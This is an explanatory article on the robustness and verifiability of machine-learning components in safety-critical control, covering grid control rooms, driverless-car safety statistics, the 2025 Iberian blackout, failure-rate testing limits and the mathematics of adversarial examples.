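# Verifiability and Robustness of Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Control

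## What is a control loop, and where do learned components enter it?

Safety-critical control keeps physical systems, such as power grids, aircraft, road vehicles and water networks, within limits that prevent injury and damage. Engineers have mostly written the rules for these systems by hand, from physical models. Increasingly, they also use *learned components*, which are machine-learning models whose behaviour comes from fitting many adjustable numbers to data. How far an operator can rely on a learned component depends on its *robustness* and its *verifiability*. A component is robust if its outputs stay acceptable under every disturbance of its inputs in some stated set, and verifiable if someone can establish this before the component is used.

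### The parts of a loop

Balancing a national power grid involves all the parts of a control loop. European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz, which holds only while generation matches consumption. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls, and in the opposite case it rises. Swissgrid, which operates Switzerland's high-voltage grid, works from schedules. The real flows depart from these schedules usually because of wrong weather or consumption forecasts, short-notice changes at power stations, or unusual flows in the international grid (Swissgrid, 2026). To correct a deviation, the company activates *control energy* by calling on contracted providers to raise or lower their output.

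Control engineers call the physical system the *plant* (here the whole grid, not a power station). Its *state* is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as the frequency, the voltage at each substation and the power on each line. Sensors measure some of those numbers, with noise and delay. The *controller* turns the measurements into a command, here an order for a certain number of megawatts. The *actuator* carries out the command. In the grid, this role belongs to the generators, batteries and flexible consumers that change their output or demand. Their response changes the state, the sensors measure it again, and the cycle repeats. A controller therefore affects its own future inputs, unlike a program that sorts photographs, so an error in one round can return in the next, larger or smaller.

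### Neural networks in one paragraph

Many learned components are neural networks, which pass a list of numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by *weights*, then adds the results and a constant to get a number z. In the most common design, called a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), the unit outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A network of ReLUs computes its output with a linear formula that depends on which units are on. Each formula is simple, but proving anything about a large network is difficult because it has so many of them.

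### Five roles

*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes the work of a grid control room as collecting data, evaluating the state of the grid, forecasting, scheduling and dispatching. A learned component can take over any of these tasks except the measuring itself, and the task determines how much time there is to catch a mistake. The times in the table are typical orders of magnitude for a power grid, and they are shorter in a vehicle.

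| Role | What it computes | When an error reaches the plant | Who stands between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | A future quantity, such as tomorrow's demand | Minutes to days later, through schedules and purchases | Usually an operator, and often a fresher forecast |
| State estimator | The present state, from incomplete measurements | Seconds to minutes, with the next command | Seldom anyone, since operators mostly see the estimate and not the raw data |
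| Safe/unsafe classifier | Whether a state, real or hypothetical, is acceptable | For a missed danger, when the dangerous event comes | An operator if there is an alarm, nobody if there is none |
| Fast substitute for an optimisation program | An approximate answer to a scheduling or dispatch problem | Minutes to hours, with the next schedule | A feasibility check or an operator, if the designer has provided one |
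| Direct controller | The command itself | Milliseconds to minutes | Nobody for the single command |

Routine use of learned components is easiest to find in forecasting. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the Texan electric load, runs two learned forecasting tools, one for the charge held in grid batteries and one for large flexible consumers. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the tools forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, with hourly updates. The main forecast averages several kinds of model, most of them built from decision trees, and a neural network provides an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff use the tools to analyse problems in the market, so a bad forecast would have to mislead a person before it could affect the grid.

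Weather services have gone further. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned model, AIFS, operationally since 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). On 1 July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures, and forecasts more than ten times as fast. The physics-based system still runs alongside AIFS at a finer resolution (9 km against 31 km), and national weather services choose between the two. Grid operators use weather forecasts to make their own forecasts of demand, wind and sun, so an error in the weather forecast can pass through a second model before it reaches any plant.

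ECMWF does not use the operational AIFS for state estimation. It still computes each forecast's starting point, the present state of the atmosphere, by physics-based data assimilation, which blends observations with an earlier forecast. In a driverless car, learned perception models help estimate the state by turning camera, laser and radar signals into a list of nearby objects with positions and speeds. An error at this stage is awkward because everything downstream can work perfectly and still produce the wrong command, such as braking that suits the estimated road but not the real one.

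Classifiers and optimisation substitutes are further from routine use, at least in Texas. ERCOT lists voltage stability assessment and the classification of *contingencies* (losses of a line or generator) among possible uses of machine learning in the power industry, but neither appears among its deployed tools. A false alarm from such a classifier wastes money or attention, but a missed danger does no harm until the contingency happens, so months of smooth operation are weak evidence that the classifier works.

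The reason to use a fast substitute is to save computing time. *Security-constrained optimal power flow* finds the cheapest way to run the generators such that the grid would also survive a contingency. ERCOT's version is slow enough to limit how many cases staff can study in real time, and ERCOT says only that machine learning may speed it up. A related problem, unit commitment, is deciding which power stations to switch on and when. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, ran a competition on it from November to March with data from the Irish power system. This research is still some distance from use in a control room, and EPRI (2026) described it as an open question whether AI could make such models more efficient while keeping the results accurate.

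Direct control already exists at scale on the road. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, runs a commercial service with no driver in the car to take over. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). On 14 October it opened the service to anyone in three more cities, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

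### Advice and automatic control

Power grids show the difference between advising and acting more clearly, because Swissgrid has moved a tool from one to the other. Its *Optimizer Autopilot* forecasts how much control energy the grid will soon need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them. It began as an advisory tool, and control-room staff were sceptical of it and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time to use. Swissgrid brought in interns to help in the control room and raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, it turned the tool into a fully automatic system in live operation.

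The operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. According to Swissgrid's project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, the general practice is to use the manually activated reserve first and save the automatic reserve for critical situations, so some margin remains if a choice turns out badly. Swissgrid's *Publication of the Strategic Grid 2040* (2026) reports that procurement costs fell from CHF 684.5 million to CHF 462.6 million in 2025, and attributes the fall mainly to better procurement processes together with the Autopilot. Low costs over a year do not rule out bad behaviour in a rare disturbance.

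GridOptions, the best-known tool of the Dutch grid operator TenneT, suggests ways to reconnect substations so that power flows around overloaded lines. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) counts it among the first AI decision aids in a transmission control room, though it relies on search rather than a learned component. According to *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues), the first version computed approximate power flows for the admissible configurations of nine substations, narrowed the candidates to about 20 or 30 plans for the day, and recomputed those with the full simulator that operators already trusted. A person then made the choice. The whole run could take an hour. Designers of learned substitutes can use the same arrangement, in which a fast approximation proposes plans and a slower, trusted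 program checks them, wherever there is time for the check.

Operators often don't have time to check a learned component's output. Koster and colleagues listened to TenneT's operators reason aloud at work and found that uncertainty falls and time pressure rises as real time approaches. A day ahead, an operator can compare plans for several possible weather patterns. In their scenario for a sudden outage, the computer has less than five minutes to search, and the operator then picks one plan. Swissgrid automated for much the same reason. Its specialists had the data but lacked the time to analyse it, and the company judged that the real-time complexity exceeded human capacity. A human in the loop therefore protects best in the slow roles. Near real time, where errors reach the plant soonest, the operator may be approving plans without time to examine them.

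Not every operator wants to follow Swissgrid. PJM, which runs a large regional grid in the United States, uses an AI tool to review applications for new grid connections, but its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that the company was not talking about autonomous operation of the grid. The boundary between pilot and routine use is also unclear. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, found tools that optimise the layout of the network "partially developed and operational" at 13 grid operators, but called the technology early-stage in the same assessment. There may be no good inventory of AI uses anywhere. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reported that New York's utility regulator ordered electric, gas and water companies in September 2026 to list every use of AI in their operations.

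### A one-variable example

A plant small enough to calculate by hand helps to keep the later arguments concrete. Let x be the deviation of some quantity from its target, let t count time steps, and let u be the controller's command. The plant obeys

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

Without control, u = 0 and the deviation grows by a fifth at each step: 1, 1.2, 1.44, and about 6.2 after ten steps. Now let the controller apply u = −0.7x. Then x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t) = 0.5x(t). The deviation halves at each step, and after ten steps less than a thousandth of it is left. (No real grid follows this equation. What it shares with real plants is that the controller has to keep working, because the system left to itself drifts away.)

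Two ReLU units are enough to write this controller as a neural network:

u = −0.7·max(0, x) + 0.7·max(0, −x).

For positive x only the left-hand unit is on, for negative x only the right-hand one, and in both cases the result is −0.7x.

### Testing, verification, validation, audit

*Testing* means running the system on chosen inputs and looking at the results. An engineer might start the example at x = 0.5, −3 and 8 and see the deviation halve each time. The result holds for those three values and suggests something about the rest. (Machine-learning practitioners speak of a "validation set" when they mean held-out test data. In the vocabulary used here, that is testing.)

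Before ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model in May 2026, it tested the existing learned ensemble with starting conditions from the new version and found that the forecasts got worse. The learned model was unchanged, but the new version's starting conditions had different characteristics from the ones it had received before. ECMWF therefore retrained the learned model on data from the new version and switched both systems on 12 May.

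*Formal verification* replaces testing on a sample of inputs with a proof. It needs a *specification*, an exact statement of which inputs count and what must hold for them. In the example, the specification is that for every x between −10 and 10, the next deviation is at most half the present one. The proof has two cases. If x is zero or positive, the left-hand unit gives u = −0.7x and the next deviation is 0.5x. If x is negative, the right-hand unit gives the same command and the same result. These two calculations cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. But a network with 100 ReLU units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, more than 10³⁰, which is too many to check one at a time.

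*Validation* checks whether the specification was the right one. Suppose the actuator in the example can deliver no more than 1 unit in either direction, and the equation leaves this out. At x = 6 the controller commands −4.2, the actuator delivers −1, and the next deviation is 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. Beyond x = 5, the plant moves further from its target at every step. Every line of the proof is still correct, but the proof assumes an actuator with no limit. A verifier can't find this mistake from the equations it is given, so someone who knows the equipment has to find it.

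Validation also includes choosing what to specify. One can require that a network's output be correct, or that the plant stay safe whatever the network does. Saman Zonouz, who researches power-system security, takes the second view in Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). The aim is a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system in it fails or is compromised by an attacker.

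A system is *auditable* if an investigator can later reconstruct what it measured, which version of the model ran, what it commanded and whether anyone overrode it. In the example, a log of commands alone would show the controller working properly at −4.2. Only a record of what the actuator delivered would reveal the fault. Such records are easier to plan for than to add later. EPRI lists "decision-auditing" among the design aims of Raphson, its AI assistant for grid studies. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from wrong input data to the program that dispatches generators. Its rule-based checks could miss some of these problems for more than six months.

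## Why is good average performance not enough?

A classifier that is 99.9% accurate and runs every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year and gets about 105 of them wrong. That might be a very good record if an operator reads the output before acting, but if the output controls the plant directly, 105 errors may be far too many, depending on how much harm a single error can cause.

The usual argument for a higher standard is that some control failures are so severe, and spread so far beyond where they start, that people tolerate them only at very low rates. Testing cannot demonstrate rates that low, so designers need other evidence. Each step of this argument holds only in some settings, and applying it everywhere could keep useful components out of service for decades.

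### How a control failure spreads

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in mainland Spain and Portugal is an unusually well-documented example. Machine learning was not its cause. The official inquiry traced it to ordinary equipment, settings and procedures. The inquiry's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), gives the sequence almost second by second. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission system operators.)

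The problem was voltage control, which depends on *reactive power*, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between devices without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Around midday the grid was oscillating, and the French and Spanish operators took their agreed countermeasures. These damped the oscillations but left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within limits. Operators had also disconnected reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest by hand. Many wind and solar plants could not help lower the voltage because they kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output,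 regardless of the voltage.

At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts in five provinces one second after that. Protection devices disconnect generators at high voltage to prevent damage to the equipment, although ENTSO-E found that many of their settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. The generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for those that remained. The inquiry's coordinator, Klaus Kaschnitz, put the "point of no return" at 12:33:18, 21 seconds after the Granada loss (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*). Automatic defence plans cut off consumers, which helps when generation is short but could not stop an overvoltage. Trains halted, and telephone and internet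 connections failed, for up to ten hours (Maturana and Blackburn, 2026, *'Perfect storm of multiple factors' behind 2025 Iberia power blackout, experts say*).

A learned controller could fail in much the same way. The countermeasures solved one problem but pushed another quantity towards its limit, and many devices then reacted alike to the same signal, faster than anyone could intervene. But the lines to France and Morocco opened at 12:33:21, and apart from a small area of southern France, the disturbance did not reach the rest of Europe's grid. Most control-room errors also don't start a cascade. For example, a poor day-ahead forecast usually just costs money. The case for very low failure rates is strongest for components that act on the plant quickly and without a check.

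### Tolerable rates and the tests they require

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with failures of control and protection equipment. Its general international standard, IEC 61508, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SIL 1 to SIL 4). For a safety function in continuous or frequent use, each level corresponds to a range of rates of dangerous failure per hour. In commercial aviation, the figure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (one in a billion hours) for each catastrophic failure condition, one that would probably destroy the aircraft.

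The aviation figure is partly a convention. European certification guidance, AMC 25.1309, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes a tenth of these accidents to failures of aircraft systems. It then divides the resulting 10⁻⁷ per flight hour among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each. A different count of conditions would give a different target, but testing would still be difficult.

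How long a test must run depends on the failure rate it needs to rule out. If a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of no failure in n hours is e^(−λn). A failure-free test rules out, with 95% confidence, every λ for which that probability is below 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The table lists the failure-free hours needed to support the highest failure rate in each range.

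| Target | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 10,000 units running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 30 hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 12.5 days |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 4 months |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 3.4 years |
| Aviation, catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 34 years |

Testing can sometimes demonstrate a safety target. A manufacturer with a large fleet could in principle demonstrate SIL 1 or SIL 2 in days, if the units met representative conditions and nobody changed the software. A maker of a few dozen turbine controllers could not, and almost no manufacturer could demonstrate a target of 10⁻⁹.

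The 99.9% accurate classifier falls far short of all these targets. At 12 decisions an hour, it makes 0.012 errors an hour. It would meet even the weakest SIL 1 rate only if no more than one error in 1,200 were dangerous, and the aviation figure only if no more than one in 12 million were.

Butler and Finelli (1993) gave the classic statement of the problem, for hand-written software, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A single unit on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 units would need 114 years. Finding and fixing faults during testing did not make the method feasible. In one experiment they analysed, removing six bugs reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued,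 the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that seldom act and that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing, while one that receives an input every hour would need 31.7 years. Testing this way also requires someone to know the right answer for every test input, and the simulated inputs must occur in the same proportions as real ones. A day-ahead forecaster seems to act seldom enough, and many computers can test copies of a neural network at once, but unusual weather combined with an unusual outage is hard to simulate in the right proportion when nobody knows how often it happens. Ashmore (2014) likewise found in *The Utility and Practicality of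 Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification was possible in at least one meaningful case, but unlikely to be practical in every one.

### Test driving, before and after release

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that developers could not establish the safety of driverless cars by test driving alone before releasing them. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that a fleet with a 20% lower death rate was safer would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same 100 cars, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are some 70 times as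 frequent as deaths, so the same comparison for injuries would take only 161 million miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind use the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is sound, but correcting the error can increase the required distance. For a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles. Human drivers would average 1.9 deaths over that distance, with a 14% chance of none, so even a record of no deaths would not show with 95% confidence that the car is safer.

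Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, objected that the assumed fleet of 100 cars is far too small. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years to cover the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate to within 20%. He is right about the fleet size, but driving 100,000 cars on public roads is no longer a test before release.

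By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison in four cities. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS also found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's figure, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). There is now strong evidence that these cars have fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers do on these streets.

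The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. Waymo's data through March 2026 imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with about 50 predicted by the benchmark, but the data don't separate deaths from serious injuries. The fleet's total distance is close to the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold applies only to a record without deaths. It is also based on a national death rate for all roads and vehicles, whereas Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

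The calculation also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but developers update the software and expand to new cities. Driving more miles cannot fix this problem. Lorenzo Strigini, a software-reliability researcher whom Jones quotes, calls such assumptions "normally wrong". He prefers to ask how much a period of safe operation should add to people's prior confidence. He and Bev Littlewood applied this reasoning to the aviation figure in 1993 and found that the limited flying before certification added almost nothing. Later work on cars led him to a similar view, that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how good the earlier evidence was.

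### How a controller changes its own inputs

These calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs in service. For grid classifiers, this assumption can fail before any control takes place. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) raised the question of how an operator could trust 99% accuracy if the test set left out critical cases. If one state in a thousand is unsafe, a classifier that labels every state "safe" is 99.9% accurate but detects none of the unsafe states.

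In a control loop, checking single outputs is generally not enough, and engineers have to reason about sequences of states, as Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a 2025 review for the particle-physics laboratory.

The plant from the previous section, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), shows how misleading a test set can be. Suppose the old controller, u = −0.7x, has kept the deviation x between −0.1 and 0.1 for a year, and developers use the year's records both to train a replacement and to test it. The correct commands in those records never exceed 0.07 in size. If the actuator can deliver up to 10 units in either direction, a network that outputs zero for every input has a test error of at most 0.7% of the actuator's maximum. But this network leaves the plant uncontrolled, so a deviation of 0.1 grows past 1 after 13 steps and past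 10 after 26. The records contain no deviations this large because the old controller prevented them.

A controller's commands change which states occur, and so change the inputs it later receives. This effect is called *feedback-induced distribution shift*. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step in familiar states, and T the number of steps. If the inputs don't depend on earlier outputs, the expected number of mistakes is εT. In a loop, a single mistake may carry the plant into unfamiliar states, where, in the worst case, the controller fails at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t more, and summing over all steps gives an expected total of about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and a day of 288 five-minute steps, the expected number of mistakes rises from about 0.3 without feedback to about 40 in the worst case with it.

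Many real loops do far better than this, because a stable loop brings the plant back after a small error. Developers can also test the new controller in a loop with a simulator in place of the plant, which would expose the useless network within seconds. The result then depends on how accurately the simulator models the plant in states the plant has rarely or never reached.

### Many copies of one model

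Engineers often protect a system against failing hardware by installing three units and using the majority output. Butler and Finelli examined whether this approach works for software. If three versions of a program each fail once in a million executions, independently of one another, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, this gives roughly 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. If the failures are not independent, two versions could fail together as often as once in a hundred hours.

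Separately written programs did not fail independently in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe. The experiment ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of the inputs on average, and they failed together much more often than independent programs would. Tests can reveal such joint failures only when they are fairly common. If they occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not show one.

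Three copies of the same trained network are worse than three separately written programs because the copies all give the same output for the same input, so voting among them can't correct a wrong one. Separately trained networks will differ, but they may have the same gaps if they learned from the same data.

The fleet calculation in the table is also less reliable when the units are identical copies. Ten thousand units gather 10,000 useful hours of experience per hour only if they meet different conditions, and during a mild week in one region their experience is mostly the same. A rare condition, such as a nationwide heat wave, can then trigger a shared fault everywhere at once. A grid keeps reserves to cover the loss of a large power station, but the combined effect of hundreds of small controllers making the same error could exceed those reserves.

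Butler and Finelli considered two responses to the testing problem and liked neither. Engineers could lower the required reliability to a level that tests can confirm, or stop trying to establish reliability by experiment. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler chose the second. They called for mathematical proof in life-critical systems, and for designs simple enough to make proof possible. Such a proof gives no failure rate for the whole system, because it doesn't cover broken sensors or mistaken specifications, but it can rule out whole classes of error that no feasible test would find.

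### Is "better than the present system" enough?

Critics of the high standard would compare a learned component with whatever it replaces. Human operators and drivers have not been proven correct, and neither have most hand-written rules. Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional software, which industry went on using despite their argument. Kalra and Paddock cite an official estimate that human error causes more than 90% of American crashes. The Iberian blackout happened under conventional control, partly because people had to switch the reactors by hand, which if anything supports more automation. Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of American state highway safety offices (GHSA), complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record.

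Delaying the use of better systems also does harm. About 32,700 people died on American roads in 2013. If driverless cars did all the driving and had 20% fewer deaths, each year without them would mean about 6,500 additional deaths. This overstates the harm from slow approval, since replacing all the cars would itself take many years. In power grids, part of the harm would be to the climate, if better forecasts and faster scheduling allow operators to use more wind and solar power and keep fewer fossil-fuelled plants on standby.

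These are serious objections, but comparison with human drivers seems a reasonable test for road traffic, where harm is frequent enough to measure and the effects of most crashes stay local. The comparison still needs care because results vary by place. Axios reports that driverless cars in the IIHS study had from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, but did slightly worse in Austin, on a small sample. The abstract of the study, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the driverless vehicles studied. Another company's software, or the same software on country roads, would need its own evidence.

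Hand-written rules are often wrong, but an engineer can read them, see which inputs they cover and correct a single line. This partly answers the objection about them, because an engineer can't inspect a neural network's weights in the same way. Human errors also differ from person to person, so a million drivers seldom make the same mistake in the same minute, whereas a million copies of one program might. Delaying full release seldom means having no release at all. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

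The comparative standard is stricter when the existing system is safer. At 25 miles per hour, the American road death rate of 2013 was about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving, some 270 times the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour for one catastrophic failure condition. A new driving system can therefore be safer than the present one and still have a death rate high enough to measure with a large fleet. A replacement for an airliner flight-control system that already meets 10⁻⁹ would have to match that figure, which is too low to measure by testing in practice.

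Large blackouts are even harder to use as a benchmark. The Iberian blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years. If a grid suffers such a blackout once every 20 years on average, its operator would have to run a new controller for about 60 years without one to show, with 95% confidence, that the controller had not made them more frequent.

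## How can a small input change upset a prediction and then the whole loop?

When a model has many inputs, changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large change in its output. Small errors add up in a similar way over successive steps of a control loop. A component can withstand strong random noise, because random changes partly cancel out, and still fail when someone chooses changes that add up.

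### The arithmetic of one prediction

Consider a classifier that computes a score from n measurements, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and labels a grid state "safe" if the score is positive. Suppose each measurement can change by at most ε. The score rises most if every measurement with a positive weight goes up by ε and every one with a negative weight goes down by ε, because every change then raises the score. The total shift is ε·Σ|wᵢ|. With 1,000 measurements, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the shift is 0.5.

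Random changes mostly cancel out. If each measurement moves up or down by 0.05 at random, the typical shift is 0.05 × 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.016. A chosen change can make an unsafe state with a score of −0.3 pass as safe, but the chance that random signs do the same is below one in 10⁷⁸, so no feasible amount of testing with random noise would reveal the problem. The gap widens with the number of inputs, because four times as many measurements would quadruple the chosen shift but only double the random one.

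A classifier becomes fragile when it relies on many faint differences, each no larger than the changes that noise or an attacker can cause. Having many inputs is not enough to make it fragile. If safe and unsafe states differed by 0.2 in every measurement, in the direction of the weights, their scores would differ by 2. A boundary halfway between them would be 1 away from each score, so a shift of 0.5 in the score would not change any label.

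### Discovery and first explanations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported this behaviour in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel, chosen to mislead a network, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits almost unreadable, but the network still classified half of them correctly.

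These *adversarial examples* also carried over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues trained separate networks on two halves of the training data. Changes computed for a network trained on one half, scaled up to 0.1 per pixel, raised the error of a network trained on the other half to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Separate training therefore only partly protects against the shared faults that make identical copies risky.

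Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples are extremely rare but scattered so densely that one lies near almost every input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the simpler explanation above, that many small changes add up in a nearly linear model. They supported it by showing that a purely linear classifier has the same weakness. Its error in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25, which left the almost black-and-white digits readable to people.

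Their training experiments also fit the arithmetic. A normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Adding random noise of the same size during training left the error at 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

However, deep networks are only piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their adversarial versions lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This contradicts the strict form of the linear explanation. A looser form may still hold, since small changes can add up across several pieces if their slopes point in roughly the same direction.

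### Slope as a measure of sensitivity

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. It is the steepest slope anywhere in the range considered. In the linear example, if the size of an input change is the largest change to any one measurement, L is Σ|wᵢ| = 10, and the worst-case shift is again 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

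For a deep network, multiplying the limits for each layer gives an upper limit on L, because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. This limit is often far too high to be useful, since a single image is unlikely to excite every layer in its most sensitive direction. Szegedy and colleagues found values between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weighted layers of AlexNet, which multiply to about 790,000. They point out that a large limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. For example, if a score is 0.3 above the threshold and L is at most 2, no change smaller than 0.15 can flip the label.

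Designers can keep the layers' limits small during training, but this can reduce accuracy. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin conclude in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that this loss is unavoidable in some settings.

### Why accurate classifiers can stay vulnerable

A small input change can upset a prediction even without a steep slope. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved that a classifier can be accurate and resistant to noise but still vulnerable on almost every input. In their simplest model, the points of each class fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres of the two balls lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at a small distance m from it.

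For m = 0.05, the balls overlap almost completely, and in three dimensions no classifier could separate them well. In high dimensions, though, nearly every point in a ball has only a tiny coordinate in any given direction, typically about 1/√n. With n = 10,000 this is 0.01, so most points lie about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side. For evenly filled balls, Sutton and colleagues' formulas then give these limits:

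- The classifier mislabels at most ½(1 − m²)^(n/2) of the points, about two in a million.
- A chosen change of length δ flips all but ½(1 − (δ − m)²)^(n/2) of them. For δ = 0.1, the exceptions are again about two in a million.
- After a random change of length up to δ, the classifier mislabels at most (1 − (m/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2). Even for δ = 0.5, ten times the distance to the boundary, this is only 0.4%.

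Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. On pairs of German traffic signs, their networks had a median accuracy of 98.5% on test images, but small chosen changes could flip the prediction for 77% of the images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When the random changes were up to twice as large as the successful chosen change, at least one of the 2,000 flipped the prediction for only 0.36% of these images. The share rose to 5.1% at five times the size and 36% at ten times.

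The theorems assume that the data are spread out, with no small region holding too large a share, and that the boundary is flat or only gently curved. They also fix the total length of the random change. If each of n sensors has noise of a fixed size, the total length grows with √n, and the chance of a random error may not shrink to zero. The theorems also need a gap between typical points and the boundary, because random noise does cause errors without one.

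The number of inputs matters most for control. For a single point near a flat boundary, Sutton and colleagues show that a random change up to five times as long as the distance to the boundary crosses it with probability at most ½(1 − 1/25)^(n/2), where n is the number of inputs. This bound is less than one in a billion for 1,000 inputs, but 41% for 10. Noise tests are therefore a poor check on a classifier that reads a whole grid or a camera image, but they may work quite well for a controller with only a few inputs.

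Researchers still disagree about how much of this applies to real data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples, since real data may have much more structure than these models assume. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also says it is unclear whether real data meet the conditions under which adversarial examples are avoidable, but its experiments show that dimension has an effect.

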